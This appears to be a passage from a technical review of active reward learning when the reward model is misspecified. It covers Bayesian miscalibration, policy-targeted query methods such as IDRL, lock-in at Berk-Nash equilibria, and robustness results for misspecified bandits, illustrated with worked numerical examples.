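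In this model, the standard deviation depends on which questions the learner asked and how many, but not on the ratings, so it is the same however badly the model fits them. After the ten ratings of A, the learner expects B to earn −0.91, with a standard deviation of 0.30. B's true value of 3 is 13 standard deviations away from that estimate.

Checking the fit would not help the learner that wrongly prefers A. After ten ratings of A, its model predicts 0.91 for a policy that always scores 1, so the fit looks excellent. The learner that rated each policy five times predicts −0.91 for A and 0.91 for B, and every rating is about 2 points above its prediction. Anyone who looked at these errors would suspect the model, even though this learner picked the better policy. Letting the learners estimate the noise from their data would make the problem worse. The learner that rated both policies would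 raise its noise estimate to about 2, and its confidence in B would fall to 91 per cent. The learner that rated only A would estimate almost no noise and become even more confident.

Suppose a learner with the constant term sees the same ten ratings of A. If *a* and θ both have the prior used above, it assigns a probability of only about 74 per cent to A being better, because it has learned the sum of *a* and θ but almost nothing about either separately. Its uncertainty about B is nearly as large as at the start, which makes an acquisition function more likely to query B. One rating of 3 for B would raise the probability that B is better to 88 per cent. The one-parameter learner would need four such ratings to rank B above A.

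By the Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem, if the model is correct and there is plenty of data, a 95 per cent Bayesian interval contains the true parameter in about 95 per cent of repeated experiments. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proves that when the model is wrong, the posterior still approaches a bell curve centred on an estimate of the best-fitting wrong model, but its width is generally wrong. In the paper's example, the learner assumes its data have a standard deviation of 1 when the true value is σ, so the interval should be σ times as wide as the one the learner computes. If σ is 3, a nominal 95 per cent interval contains the best-fitting value only about 49 per cent of the time, and if σ is below 1, the interval is too wide.

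That error in width is separate from the error in the A/B example. A learner could correct the width and still have an interval around the wrong value, because its questions were mostly about A. If it receives only noise-free ratings of A, its interval for the best-fitting value of 1 is too wide, yet it is still nearly certain of the wrong policy.

### Adaptive and random questions compared

In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022), Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues tested whether the harm depends on misspecification. The true relationship in their simulations was a quadratic curve with added noise. A learner took 100 measurements between 0 and 100, either at random or where it expected the most information about its parameters, and then predicted the values at new points drawn evenly from the whole range. Sloman and colleagues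 ran 1,000 simulated experiments each for linear, quadratic and cubic models.

With the quadratic and cubic classes, which both contain the true function, the adaptive learner improved faster than the random one, and both learners approached the lowest possible loss. With straight lines, the adaptive learner ended up with worse predictions than the random one. As with the thermostat that assumed a linear reward, its questions were concentrated at the two ends of the range, so the line it fitted to the curve was wrong in the middle.

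The excess loss also grew with misspecification, which Sloman and colleagues measured as the divergence between the truth and the best-fitting line on the target distribution. Excess loss and misspecification had a correlation of 0.95 across the straight-line experiments. An extended version of the paper reports that the findings also apply to a preference-learning problem.

When Sloman and colleagues raised the straight-line model's assumed noise variance from 100 to 1,000, leaving the true variance at 100, the excess loss almost disappeared. Their explanation is that a noisier model's predictions are more spread out and so overlap more with the truth. This helps a learner scored on the probabilities it assigns to new observations, but it may not help one that has to choose a policy. In the A/B example, raising the assumed noise variance from 1 to 10 lowers the learner's confidence from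 99.9 to 76 per cent after ten ratings of A. It still picks A, and after a hundred ratings of A its confidence is back at 99.9 per cent.

### How large the error can become

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a slightly misspecified reward class can lead to a large error when the training cases and the target cases have different distributions. They assume that the class contains a function whose prediction is within ε of the truth on every case. They also define a density ratio C, the largest ratio of a case's frequency in the target distribution to its frequency in the training data. If C is 25, some cases are 25 times as common in use as in training.

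The learner fits by least squares, choosing the function with the smallest average squared error on n training cases. For a class of N functions, with probability at least 1 − δ, its average squared error on the target distribution is at most a constant times

Cε² + C log(N/δ)/n

The second term shrinks to zero as answers accumulate. If the class is correct, ε is zero and only this term remains, so the mismatch between training and target requires at most about C times as many answers. This fits the Bayesian argument that selection does no lasting harm under a correct model. The first term doesn't depend on n. Although the class contains a function whose squared error is at most ε² on any distribution, least squares may return another whose error is C times as large. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification.

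They also prove that the first term can't be improved for least squares. For any ε and C with √C × ε at most one half, there is a problem in which least squares with unlimited data has an error arbitrarily close to Cε². Two functions are enough to construct it. For example, suppose ε = 0.05, C = 25, and the true value is 0.5 everywhere. The training cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the target cases all lie in the first 4 per cent of that range.

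The good function predicts 0.55 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.0025 on both distributions. The bad function predicts exactly 0.5 on most of the range and 0.74 on the first 4 per cent, where its squared error is 0.0576. Few training cases fall in that region, so its average error over the training cases is only 0.0023. Least squares therefore picks the bad function, because its small gains on the rest of the range outweigh its large error there. On the target cases, its error is 23 times that of the good function, and the factor approaches 25 as 0.74 is raised towards 0.75.

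Allowing the learner to blend the two functions doesn't solve the problem. In the limiting case, the best blend on the training data is half of each, and its target error is still 9ε². Another fitting method in the same paper, disagreement-based regression, avoids the amplification. But if the class is close to the truth only on average over the training cases, no method that must return a member of the class can always avoid it, because the class might contain only the bad function.

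The theorem describes a worst case, and Amortila and colleagues leave open how common serious amplification is in practice. The theorem also assumes that training cases are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. This isn't true for an adaptive learner, but the best-fitting wrong model still depends on the learner's mix of questions in the same way.

A learner can pick the wrong policy with far less amplification of error than the theorem allows. In the A/B example, the function with the smallest worst-case error has θ = −1 and is wrong by 2 on each policy, so ε² is 4. Suppose the target distribution contains A and B equally but only a tenth of the ratings are about B. Then C is 5, and the theorem's logic allows an average squared error of up to 20, even with unlimited data. The fitted value of θ = 0.6 gives squared errors of 0.16 on A and 12.96 on B, an average of 6.56. That is only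 about 1.6 times the average squared error at θ = −1, but it is enough to reverse the ranking of the two policies.

The density ratio C also grows as a policy's share of the ratings shrinks. If B's share falls from 10 to 1 per cent, C rises from 5 to 50. If the learner collects no ratings for B, C is infinite and the theorem gives no bound on the error.

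## Queries aimed at finding the best policy

A learner that only has to find a good policy can leave much of the reward function unknown. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that collects food for a person on a small grid containing a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. The robot has time for four moves. It knows that more food is always better, but it has to ask for ratings to learn how much the person likes each item. Only two routes could be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot only has to ask about the apple and the corn to choose between them. To build a reward model that is accurate everywhere, it would have to ask about all four items.

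Those two questions are policy-targeted queries, chosen because their answers help identify the best policy, whether or not they make the reward model more accurate overall.

### Information Directed Reward Learning

Lindner and colleagues' method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), compares policies by their return, the total reward a policy collects on average:

G(π) = the sum over all states s of f_π(s) × r(s)

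Here r(s) is the reward in state s, and f_π(s) is the expected number of times policy π visits that state, with later visits usually counting for less. A learner that is uncertain about r is also uncertain about G.

Each round starts with Thompson sampling. The learner draws several reward functions from its posterior and takes the best policy for each as a candidate. A policy that is best only under very improbable reward functions will rarely be a candidate.

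The learner then finds the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain:

π₁, π₂ = the pair of candidates with the largest H(G(π) − G(π′) | D)

H is the entropy and D is the set of questions and answers so far. Next, it looks for the question that should reveal most about that difference:

q* = the question with the largest I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q | D)

I is the expected information gain. The learner makes the query, updates its posterior and starts the next round, often with new candidates. When its budget runs out, it trains a final policy on the posterior mean reward function.

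In the food example, suppose the robot's beliefs about the four items are independent normal distributions, with a standard deviation of 2 for the cherry and the pear and 1 for the apple and the corn. The difference in return between the two routes is the apple's reward minus the corn's, which has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. With normal beliefs, the second formula selects the question that would leave the smallest variance in this difference. An exact rating of the apple would reduce the variance to 1, and then rating the corn would reduce it to zero, while an exact rating of the cherry or the pear would leave it at 2. A learner that maximised information gain about the reward itself would start with the cherry or the pear, because their rewards are the most uncertain.

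Asking about the cherry would be useful if the reward model linked it to the apple, for instance through a shared feature for sweetness. Whether a question looks useful therefore depends on the reward class as well as the policies.

Lindner and colleagues considered a more direct criterion, the information gained about which policy is optimal. But the learner would need the probability that each possible policy is optimal, which is usually infeasible to compute, and it might waste questions distinguishing policies with almost the same return. Learning each candidate's return separately would also waste questions. For example, a rating of the cherry makes both returns more certain without helping the robot choose between the two policies.

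When beliefs are normally distributed, the first formula depends only on how uncertain the difference between two policies is, so it can select a pair in which one policy is already well ahead. Thompson sampling limits this problem because it seldom produces a policy that has little chance of being the best.

In smaller problems, the reward model is a Gaussian process, which gives a joint normal distribution over the rewards of all states, so the learner can compute both formulas exactly. For larger problems, Lindner and colleagues train a neural network on comparisons and treat only its last layer as Bayesian. Finding new policies from scratch in every round would take too long, so the learner keeps three candidate policies and retrains them at intervals.

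### Other criteria

IDRL had two predecessors that also take account of policies. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, consider a robot that learns how a user weighs the features of a path, such as its length or its distance from other vehicles. Each set of weights gives every path a cost and has a cheapest path. If P is cheapest under one set of weights and Q under another, the regret of choosing P when the second set is right is

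regret = cost of P under Q's weights / cost of Q under Q's weights

If path Q has a cost of 10 under its own weights and path P has a cost of 15 under those same weights, the regret of choosing P is the ratio, 1.5. The learner adds the regret of choosing Q when P's weights are correct, multiplies the sum by the posterior probabilities of both sets of weights, and shows the user the pair with the highest score. This is meant to reduce the worst plausible loss, so the user compares two paths that could each be right and that have high regret under each other's weights.

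Wilde and colleagues used simulated users to compare maximum regret with a rule that maximises information about the weights. In one task, a robot had to cross a building with 18 areas that the user had marked as desirable or undesirable. With maximum regret, the robot found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions. With the information rule, the average path's cost was still about 15 per cent above that of the best path after eight questions. The two rules estimated the weights equally badly. In a simpler driving task, they did about equally well overall. Maximum regret did worse in Lindner and colleagues' experiments than Wilde and colleagues had reported, but Lindner's group had no access to the original code and could not establish why.

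The other predecessor is expected policy divergence, from Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*. For each possible question, the learner imagines a rating, refits the reward model and updates its policy. It then compares this policy, π*, with π̃, the policy it would have reached without the extra rating:

EPD = E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, and E is the average over the ratings that the model considers possible. The learner asks the question with the highest value and stops when no rating is likely to change the policy by more than a set amount. In a simulated reaching task, Daniel and colleagues found that this method needed fewer ratings than an older rule to earn about as much reward, because the older rule kept refining the reward model after the policy had settled.

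A large change in policy may bring little improvement. If two routes have almost the same return, a slightly different rating can switch the robot from one to the other with almost no gain. IDRL outperformed expected policy divergence in Lindner and colleagues' gridworlds, and they attribute this to the difference between changing a policy and finding the best one. Expected policy divergence also requires a lot of computation, since the learner must compute a new policy for every question it considers.

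| Criterion | What the learner tries to reduce | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain on the reward | Uncertainty about the whole reward function | Whatever is most informative about any part of the reward |
| Maximum regret | The worst plausible loss from acting on the wrong reward | Two plausible paths, each a costly mistake if the other is right |
| Expected policy divergence | The chance that another answer would change the policy | The outcome whose rating would change the policy most |
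| IDRL | Uncertainty about the difference in return between two candidates | Whatever is most informative about that difference |

A criterion can refer to policies and still select queries that do little to identify the best one. One older rule picks the state where an expert's choice of action is most uncertain. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a state where the learner knows which action is best but is unsure of its exact reward. The expert's probability of choosing an action depends on that reward, so the state still counts as uncertain, and the rule can pick it ahead of one where the best action is unknown.

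Queries aimed at learning the whole reward can also work well. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an expert answered each query with a demonstration in a simulated lunar lander. Queries chosen by information gain about the reward did far better than random queries, as did those chosen by a criterion based on the risk of regret.

### The experiments on IDRL

In their 2021 experiments, Lindner and colleagues simulated the expert's answers from a known reward function. This let them measure the learned policy's regret, which they define as the best policy's return minus the learned policy's return.

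The gains were clearest with two simulated robots, a swimmer and a four-legged "ant", which had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The learner could request ratings of 20 short clips. The table shows the regret after those ratings, with IDRL's results broken down by how often it updated its candidate policies. Expected improvement is a standard criterion for finding the question with the highest reward.

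| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain on the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, 20 updates | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, 4 updates | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, 2 updates | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, 1 update | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL found much better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward model. In the small test environments, its reward model usually had a larger error over the whole state space than the other methods' models. Its advantage in the corridors depended on keeping the candidates up to date. With a single update at the start, the swimmer's regret rose from 2.4 to 7.6, although this was still better than uniform sampling. But frequent updates are slow. The full version took about 40 hours in each corridor, compared with two or three for the other methods.

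Two toy problems isolate reasons for the gains. In the first, the agent moves along a chain of 20 states and has no choice of direction in the first ten, so knowing the rewards there is less useful. In the second, it chooses between a path that gives a reward of 0.8 in every state and one with a higher peak but a lower average. The agent can't stay at the peak, so queries aimed at finding the highest single reward are misdirected. When the learner chose between simulated driving styles, however, IDRL was only slightly better than information gain on the reward.

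Lindner and colleagues also tested the neural-network version on eight standard control tasks, with 1,400 comparisons and five runs per task. IDRL learned good policies faster on average, but it was clearly ahead on a hopping robot, about level on a walking one, and worse than uniform sampling on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. HalfCheetah was the only task on which they had tuned the method's settings, so a lack of tuning probably doesn't explain the poor result.

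IDRL also had trouble on HalfCheetah in a later test by other researchers. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, adapted IDRL to a setting where the robot's behaviour has already been recorded and the learner chooses which states to have labelled with rewards. They measured how many labels each method needed to approach the performance of a policy trained with every reward known. In a medium-sized maze, IDRL reached 95 per cent of that performance with labels for 0.32 per cent of the states, while uniform sampling needed 2.25 per cent. On HalfCheetah, IDRL needed labels for 2.20 per cent of the states to reach 80 per cent, about six times the 0.36 per cent that uniform sampling needed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differences in return are easier to estimate in a maze than in a problem with as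 many dimensions as HalfCheetah.

In the 2021 experiments with Gaussian processes, the reward class generally fitted the true reward well. The gridworld model learned a separate reward for each type of object, and the true rewards were defined the same way. The true driving and corridor rewards were weighted sums of the features given to the model, and in the chain, Lindner and colleagues drew the true reward from the learner's own prior. The neural networks were flexible, but nothing guaranteed that they could represent the true reward. None of these experiments deliberately used a reward class too small to contain the true reward. The Bayesian argument for ignoring the selection rule therefore applies, at least approximately, to the corridor experiments, where the gains were large.

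### The pool of questions

The criterion scores queries, but the learner can choose only from those in its pool. Lindner and colleagues designed IDRL to work with any pool and used several. In the gridworld, the pool included a query about every state. In the corridors, it contained clips of a noisy exploration policy that travelled the whole length, so the criterion alone determined where the queries were concentrated. The learner first chose clips from near the start, then clips from farther along as the robot learned to move.

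In the eight control tasks, IDRL chose from a narrower pool, which held only clips of the current policy and the candidate policies. The other methods had only clips of the current policy. To make the comparison fairer, Lindner and colleagues also ran IDRL without the candidates' clips. It usually did worse, but it did better on a swimming robot. They suspect the choice of pool caused much of the variation between tasks.

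The pool of candidate queries can also determine which criterion appears to perform better. In Wilde and colleagues' driving tasks, the information rule chose from 500,000 pairs of random paths, while maximum regret chose from 40,000 pairs of paths that were each optimal for some weights. Giving the information rule optimal paths made no difference in these tasks. In the building with marked areas, the information rule performed very poorly with random paths, so Wilde and colleagues gave both rules the same pool.

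Practical limits can also narrow the pool. Daniel and colleagues' robot could query only outcomes it had already produced, because it couldn't produce others on request.

In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to reach a goal on a square map and plotted the clips that two common rules selected for comparison. One rule chose at random, and the other chose clips on which several reward models disagreed. Both mostly selected clips from places the current policy no longer went. When Hu and colleagues restricted the pool of clips to recent behaviour, the agent learned faster. In simulated locomotion tasks, performance fell when 20 or 50 per cent of the comparisons came from the agent's whole history instead.

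If a learner neglects a good policy, the remedy depends on whether the cause is the pool of clips or the criterion for choosing queries. If the pool contains no clips of the policy, changing the criterion won't help. Adding clips won't help IDRL if no candidate policy makes them relevant, because their expected information gain will be close to zero.

### Two effects on sampling bias

When a learner's purpose is to act, the target distribution consists of the states its final policy will visit. Policy-targeted queries can bring the training data closer to that distribution. Zhang and colleagues prove a supporting result, assuming that the reward is linear in known features and the environment has a similar linear structure. The loss from having too few labels is at most proportional to the reward model's typical uncertainty in the states the best policy visits, so uncertainty about states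 it avoids isn't part of the bound.

The match is only partial, because IDRL looks for differences between candidates. The food robot collects the cherry on either route but never asks for the cherry's rating. If the person disliked cherries, the robot would not find out, because it assumes that more food is always better and so has no candidate that avoids the cherry.

A reward model may also have to work in environments the learner hasn't seen, where the best policy may depend on rewards that made no difference in training. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best choice for such environments. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant whose user dislikes stopovers and overnight flights. In training, the assistant finds the best choice, a $7 nonstop flight, without learning how the user feels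 about overnight flights. Later it buys a cheap overnight flight that the user doesn't want.

Mindermann and colleagues avoid this by maximising information about the reward itself. Their assistant asks the user to choose between two reward functions, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, so the answer wouldn't help an assistant that only had to choose among the training flights. But the assistant learns from it to avoid overnight flights in future. In simulations with 20 questions, choosing questions this way led to much lower regret in new environments than choosing them at random.

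Even in a single environment, the learner doesn't know which states the best policy visits. Zhang and colleagues' method prioritizes states from which the current policy can reach places that look valuable, but gives some weight to the rest of the recorded data in case its value estimates are wrong. IDRL relies on candidate policies that come from its own reward model. If that model is wrong and has ruled out the best policy, IDRL is unlikely to query the states that only that policy visits. This can lead to lock-in, where the learner's policy produces only data that confirm it.

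## How these queries can settle on the wrong policy when the reward model is too simple

A learner that uses policy-targeted queries repeatedly gets candidate policies from its posterior, chooses questions based on those candidates, and updates the posterior with the answers. If the reward class is too simple, the posterior can narrow around a wrong value. The learner then has fewer candidates and is less likely to ask the question that would expose the mistake.

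In the A/B example, A earns 1 and B earns 3, but under the class r = θx the learner prefers A whenever B's share p of the ratings is below 25 per cent. So far p has been fixed, but in the loop it depends on the learner's preferences.

### Where the loop can come to rest

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe the states in which such a learner can settle. A Berk-Nash equilibrium has two conditions:

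1. The learner's behaviour is optimal given its beliefs.
2. Its beliefs give all their probability to the parameter values that minimise the expected divergence K(θ, σ), where σ is the mix of data that the behaviour itself produces.

Here the beliefs only have to be the best fit the model class allows, whereas an ordinary Nash equilibrium requires them to be correct.

Suppose the learner gets ratings only of the policy it follows. The best fit is θ = 1 if it always follows A and θ = −3 if it always follows B. Each fit ranks the followed policy first, so both conditions hold in either case. The model also predicts every rating the learner gets perfectly, so a learner that follows A has no sign that anything is wrong.

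In a third equilibrium, exactly a quarter of the ratings are about B and the learner is indifferent. This equilibrium is unstable because one extra rating of A makes θ positive, so the learner favours A, which leads to more ratings of A.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an optimising learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but they don't prove that it must settle down. In *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2016), they extend the idea from single actions to policies, where the data come from the situations a policy leads to. In one of their examples, a worker doesn't realise that layoffs are more common when new jobs are scarce, so the worker becomes too pessimistic about finding another job and accepts wages that are too low.

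A learner can also settle on the wrong policy when its reward class contains the true reward function. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example with two possible reward functions, one true and one false. The false function fits the data at least as well as the true one unless the data include a particular action in a particular state. The policy that is best under the false function never takes that action. A learner that refits its reward model and then follows the best policy under that model therefore stays below the optimum in every round.

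Trying the missing action would show that the function is false. The learner at A is harder to correct because its reward class is wrong, and it would have to try B more than a quarter of the time before its preference changed. Esponda and Pouzo make the general point that wrong beliefs can survive even persistent experimentation when the model is misspecified.

### A run with Thompson sampling

An equilibrium at A does harm only if learners reach it. Suppose the learner has the same standard normal prior and assumes the same noise as before, though the ratings again have none. In each round, it draws a value of θ from its posterior and asks for a rating of only the policy that is best for that value.

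After n ratings, all of A, the posterior has mean n/(n + 1) and standard deviation 1/√(n + 1). The chance that the next draw is positive, and that the learner asks about A again, is

P(next rating is about A) = Φ(n / √(n + 1))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Ratings so far, all of A | Posterior mean of θ | Chance that the next is also about A | Chance that all ratings up to and including the next are about A |
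|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.760 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.876 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.933 | 0.311 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.963 | 0.299 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.979 | 0.293 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.286 |

The last column is the running product of the column before it. It levels off at about 0.285 because the chance of asking about B shrinks roughly exponentially as ratings of A accumulate. So in about 28 per cent of runs the learner never asks about B, however long it continues, and in about 49 per cent it never asks about A. In the remaining runs it asks about both, but a few of these also end at A, which brings the total that settle on the worse policy to about 31 per cent. The outcome depends mostly on the first few draws, which are determined by chance and the prior.

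If the reward model includes the missing constant term, with the same prior as θ, the learner eventually asks about B. Ratings of A leave it unsure about B, so the chance that it asks about A again never rises above 76 per cent. The probability of ten ratings of A in a row is 2.6 per cent, compared with 28.6 per cent under the one-parameter class, and each further rating of A cuts the 2.6 per cent by about a quarter.

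Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, classify what Thompson sampling does with two actions and two models of their rewards. The interesting cases are those in which the models recommend different actions:

- **Self-confirming:** each model fits better on data from the action it recommends. The learner eventually settles on one of the models, and chance decides which.
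- **Uniform dominance:** one model fits better whichever action the learner takes, so the learner settles on that model.
- **Self-defeating:** each model fits worse on data from the action it recommends. The learner keeps switching and never settles.

If θ could only be 1 or −3, the A/B example would be self-confirming. With θ = 1, the model recommends A and predicts its rating exactly, and with θ = −3, it does the same for B.

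In Esponda and Pouzo's example of a self-defeating model, a seller learning about demand can charge 2 or 10. It sells 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price earns more, 68 against 20. The seller assumes that demand falls along a straight line, but the range of lines it considers excludes the true one. When it has charged only the low price, its best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, worth 100, so it raises the price. When it has charged only the high price, every best-fitting line favours the low price, so it switches back. In the only equilibrium, the seller mixes the two prices, charging the low one 35 times out of 36.

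This seller keeps generating evidence against its model and loses fairly little, whereas a self-confirming learner that settles on the wrong action takes the full loss from it in every round. Dai and colleagues expect that the more models a learner has, the less likely it is to keep switching among all of them, and that a learner with many models will usually settle on one or a few.

### What the trap requires

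The Thompson-sampling learner rated only the policy it had just picked. IDRL can ask about either policy, and its criterion does not favour one over the other here. The difference in return between A and B is 2θ. A rating of A measures θ and a rating of B measures −θ. Either one reduces the variance of θ from 1/(n + 1) to 1/(n + 2), so the two questions have the same expected information gain.

If the learner breaks ties by tossing a coin, roughly half its ratings will be of B, θ will approach −1, and it will choose the right policy. With ten ratings, it would choose A only if two or fewer were of B, which happens 5.5 per cent of the time. If it instead breaks ties by always taking the first item on its list, and that item is A, it will never query B.

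An exact tie is unusual, but a very small difference would break it. If the learner assumed slightly less noise in ratings of A than in ratings of B, a rating of A would always be a little more informative, and the learner would ask only about A. Under this reward class, a rating of A seems to reveal as much about B as a rating of B would, so asking only about A appears to lose nothing.

The learner can avoid this problem by asking the person to compare A with B. No θ matches both rewards, but θ = −1 matches their difference, making B better by exactly 2. A learner that asked only for these comparisons would therefore have a correct model of the answers. If it also knew that the person always picks the better policy, a single answer would rule out every positive θ.

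A noisy comparison carries less weight. Suppose the learner has already received ten ratings of A and models comparisons as Bradley–Terry choices. The most probable θ becomes negative only when answers favouring B outnumber those favouring A by more than ten. A person who follows the Bradley–Terry rule picks B 88 per cent of the time, so reaching a lead of ten takes about 13 comparisons on average. That is a fairly small number, but the learner will make those comparisons only if its rule for choosing queries selects them.

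Lock-in at A therefore happens only if something prevents questions about B. A narrow pool could do this, such as the one used by Daniel and colleagues, whose robot could ask only about outcomes it had already produced. Restricting questions to recent behaviour, which Hu and colleagues found speeds up learning, could have the same effect.

The learner can also dismiss a policy too early. If it dropped any policy with less than a 5 per cent chance of being the best, it would drop B after four ratings of A. IDRL has no explicit cut-off, but it finds candidates by drawing rewards from its posterior. After ten ratings of A, even a set of twenty draws would have only about a 2.5 per cent chance of including one that favours B. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) describes a related weakness in BayesGap, an earlier algorithm for finding the best of several options.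 BayesGap stopped testing options it estimated to be poor, even though those tests can be informative about the other options, and this made it less effective.

Comparisons can also mislead a learner when there are more than two options. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains chat assistants on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO still fits a reward function, implicit in the assistant's probabilities, and that the number of times a pair is compared determines its weight in the fit.

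Their example has three replies with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The assistant has a single adjustable parameter, α, so the rewards it can represent for these replies are α, −α and 0, respectively. If nearly all the comparisons are between the replies worth 2 and 1, the best fit has α = 1, which gives implied rewards of 1, −1 and 0 and ranks the best reply last. This happens even with unlimited data from people who follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly. If all three pairs are equally common, α is about −0.43 and the best reply ranks first. If only the other two pairs are equally common, the reply worth 2 ranks above the reply worth 3 once comparisons between the replies worth 2 and 1 make up more than about 65 per cent of the total.

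An active learner with all three pairs in its pool would probably do well here. Before any comparisons have been answered, an information-gain rule would select the replies worth 2 and 3, because their predicted difference, 2α, varies the most, and comparing them leads to the right answer. But a learner that started with the misleading pair, and then discarded the reply with the lowest predicted reward, would discard the best reply.

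### When any mix of questions will do

Even when the reward model is misspecified, some problems are safe whatever the learner asks. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) defines a class of such problems for bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several actions, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. A problem is robust if the fitted model ranks the best arm first for every possible mix of observations.

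In their main example, two arms have true rewards of 20 and 3. Each has one feature, with values of 3 and 1, and the model predicts θ times the feature. To match the first arm exactly, θ must be 20/3, or about 6.67. To match the second, it must be 3. No value matches both, and even the best compromise is wrong by 2.75 on each arm. With n₁ observations of the first arm and n₂ of the second, the least-squares fit is

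θ = (9n₁ × 6.67 + n₂ × 3) / (9n₁ + n₂)

The fitted θ is a weighted average of the two values that fit each arm exactly, so it lies between 3 and 6.67. Any positive θ gives the first arm three times the predicted reward of the second. The learner therefore ranks the better arm first even if all its data come from the worse arm.

The same reasoning gives a general test for linear models. A model with d weights can match d arms exactly if their features are linearly independent. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that a problem is robust if and only if every such exact fit ranks the best arm first. The condition is sufficient because any least-squares fit is a weighted average of the exact fits, and if several sets of weights rank the same arm first, so does their average.

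The A/B example fails this test because fitting A exactly gives θ = 1, which ranks A above B. Fitting B exactly gives θ = −3.

A problem's robustness depends on whether the features rank the arms correctly, not on the size of the model's error. With features of 3 and 1 and positive rewards, the model always favours the arm with the larger feature, so the problem is robust only if that arm has the higher reward. If the second arm's reward is 18 instead of 3, the best compromise is wrong by 8.5 on each arm, more than four times the difference between their rewards. The problem is still robust, because the exact fits to the two arms, 6.67 and 18, are both positive.

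Standard algorithms work on robust problems without modification. Banerjee and Gopalan prove this for two common ones, ε-greedy and LinUCB. They show that cumulative regret, the total reward lost compared with choosing the best arm every time, grows no faster than about √T over T rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks to zero. In round t, ε-greedy takes a random arm with probability 1/√t and otherwise takes the arm that looks best. LinUCB takes the arm with the highest reward still plausible given the data. The LinUCB result excludes problems on the boundary of the robust region.

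The ε-greedy rule would not correct a learner that has settled on A. Over 10,000 rounds, it makes about 200 random choices, about 100 of which are B. If A is ahead early on, B's share of the data falls towards 1 per cent, far below the 25 per cent needed to reverse the preference.

### Results for bandits with the wrong model

*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) gives the strongest negative result. For any algorithm that achieves the best possible rate of regret on every linear problem, there is a problem with only one non-linear arm on which its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it keeps choosing worse arms for as long as it runs.

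The proof relies on the fact that an efficient algorithm rarely tries inferior arms. Suppose an algorithm has 10,000 rounds and 101 arms, and is guaranteed to choose inferior arms only about 300 times when the linear model is correct. It tries the 100 inferior arms three times each on average, so it tries at least one of them no more than three times. If that arm's reward is raised until it is the best, and the other arms are unchanged, the algorithm tries it so rarely that there is a fair chance it will behave as before and miss the change. Testing every arm often enough to detect such a change would waste too many rounds when the linear model is correct.

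Ghosh and colleagues also show that OFUL, an optimistic algorithm of the same kind as LinUCB, can get stuck on the worse arm even when there are only two. The arms have features of 1 and 2. Suppose their rewards are −1 and 1. If the learner starts with enough rounds on the first arm, it estimates θ at about −1, predicts a reward of −2 for the second arm, and keeps choosing the first.

The problem also appeared in a test based on real data. Ghosh and colleagues grouped records from a Yahoo search-ranking dataset into 500 arms with 50 features. A linear model's predictions were wrong by 0.15 on average, compared with an average reward of 1.13. OFUL had higher regret than an algorithm that ignored the features and learned about each arm separately.

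Positive results depend on where the errors fall. Much of the theory assumes only that the model is within ε of the truth everywhere, and in that case regret proportional to εT is unavoidable in the worst case. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, assume instead that the error shrinks as an action gets closer to the best:

|f(x) − f₀(x)| ≤ ρ × (f* − f₀(x))

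Here f₀(x) is the true reward of action x, f(x) is the reward predicted by some function f in the class, f* is the highest true reward, and ρ is a number below 1. If ρ is 0.3 and the highest true reward is 10, the prediction may be off by 0.6 for an action worth 8 and by 3 for an action worth 0, but it must be exact for the best action. These limits ensure that the action with the highest predicted reward also has the highest true reward.

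Under this condition, LinUCB again has regret of about √T, but the theorem requires ρ to be less than about 1/(8d√log T), where d is the number of features. For one feature and a trillion rounds, that is roughly 0.024 with the theorem's other constants set to 1. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the limit to a constant divided by √d, regardless of the number of rounds. Its algorithm discards actions in stages. Discarding them early does no harm here, because the error for each action is small compared with how much worse that action is than the best.

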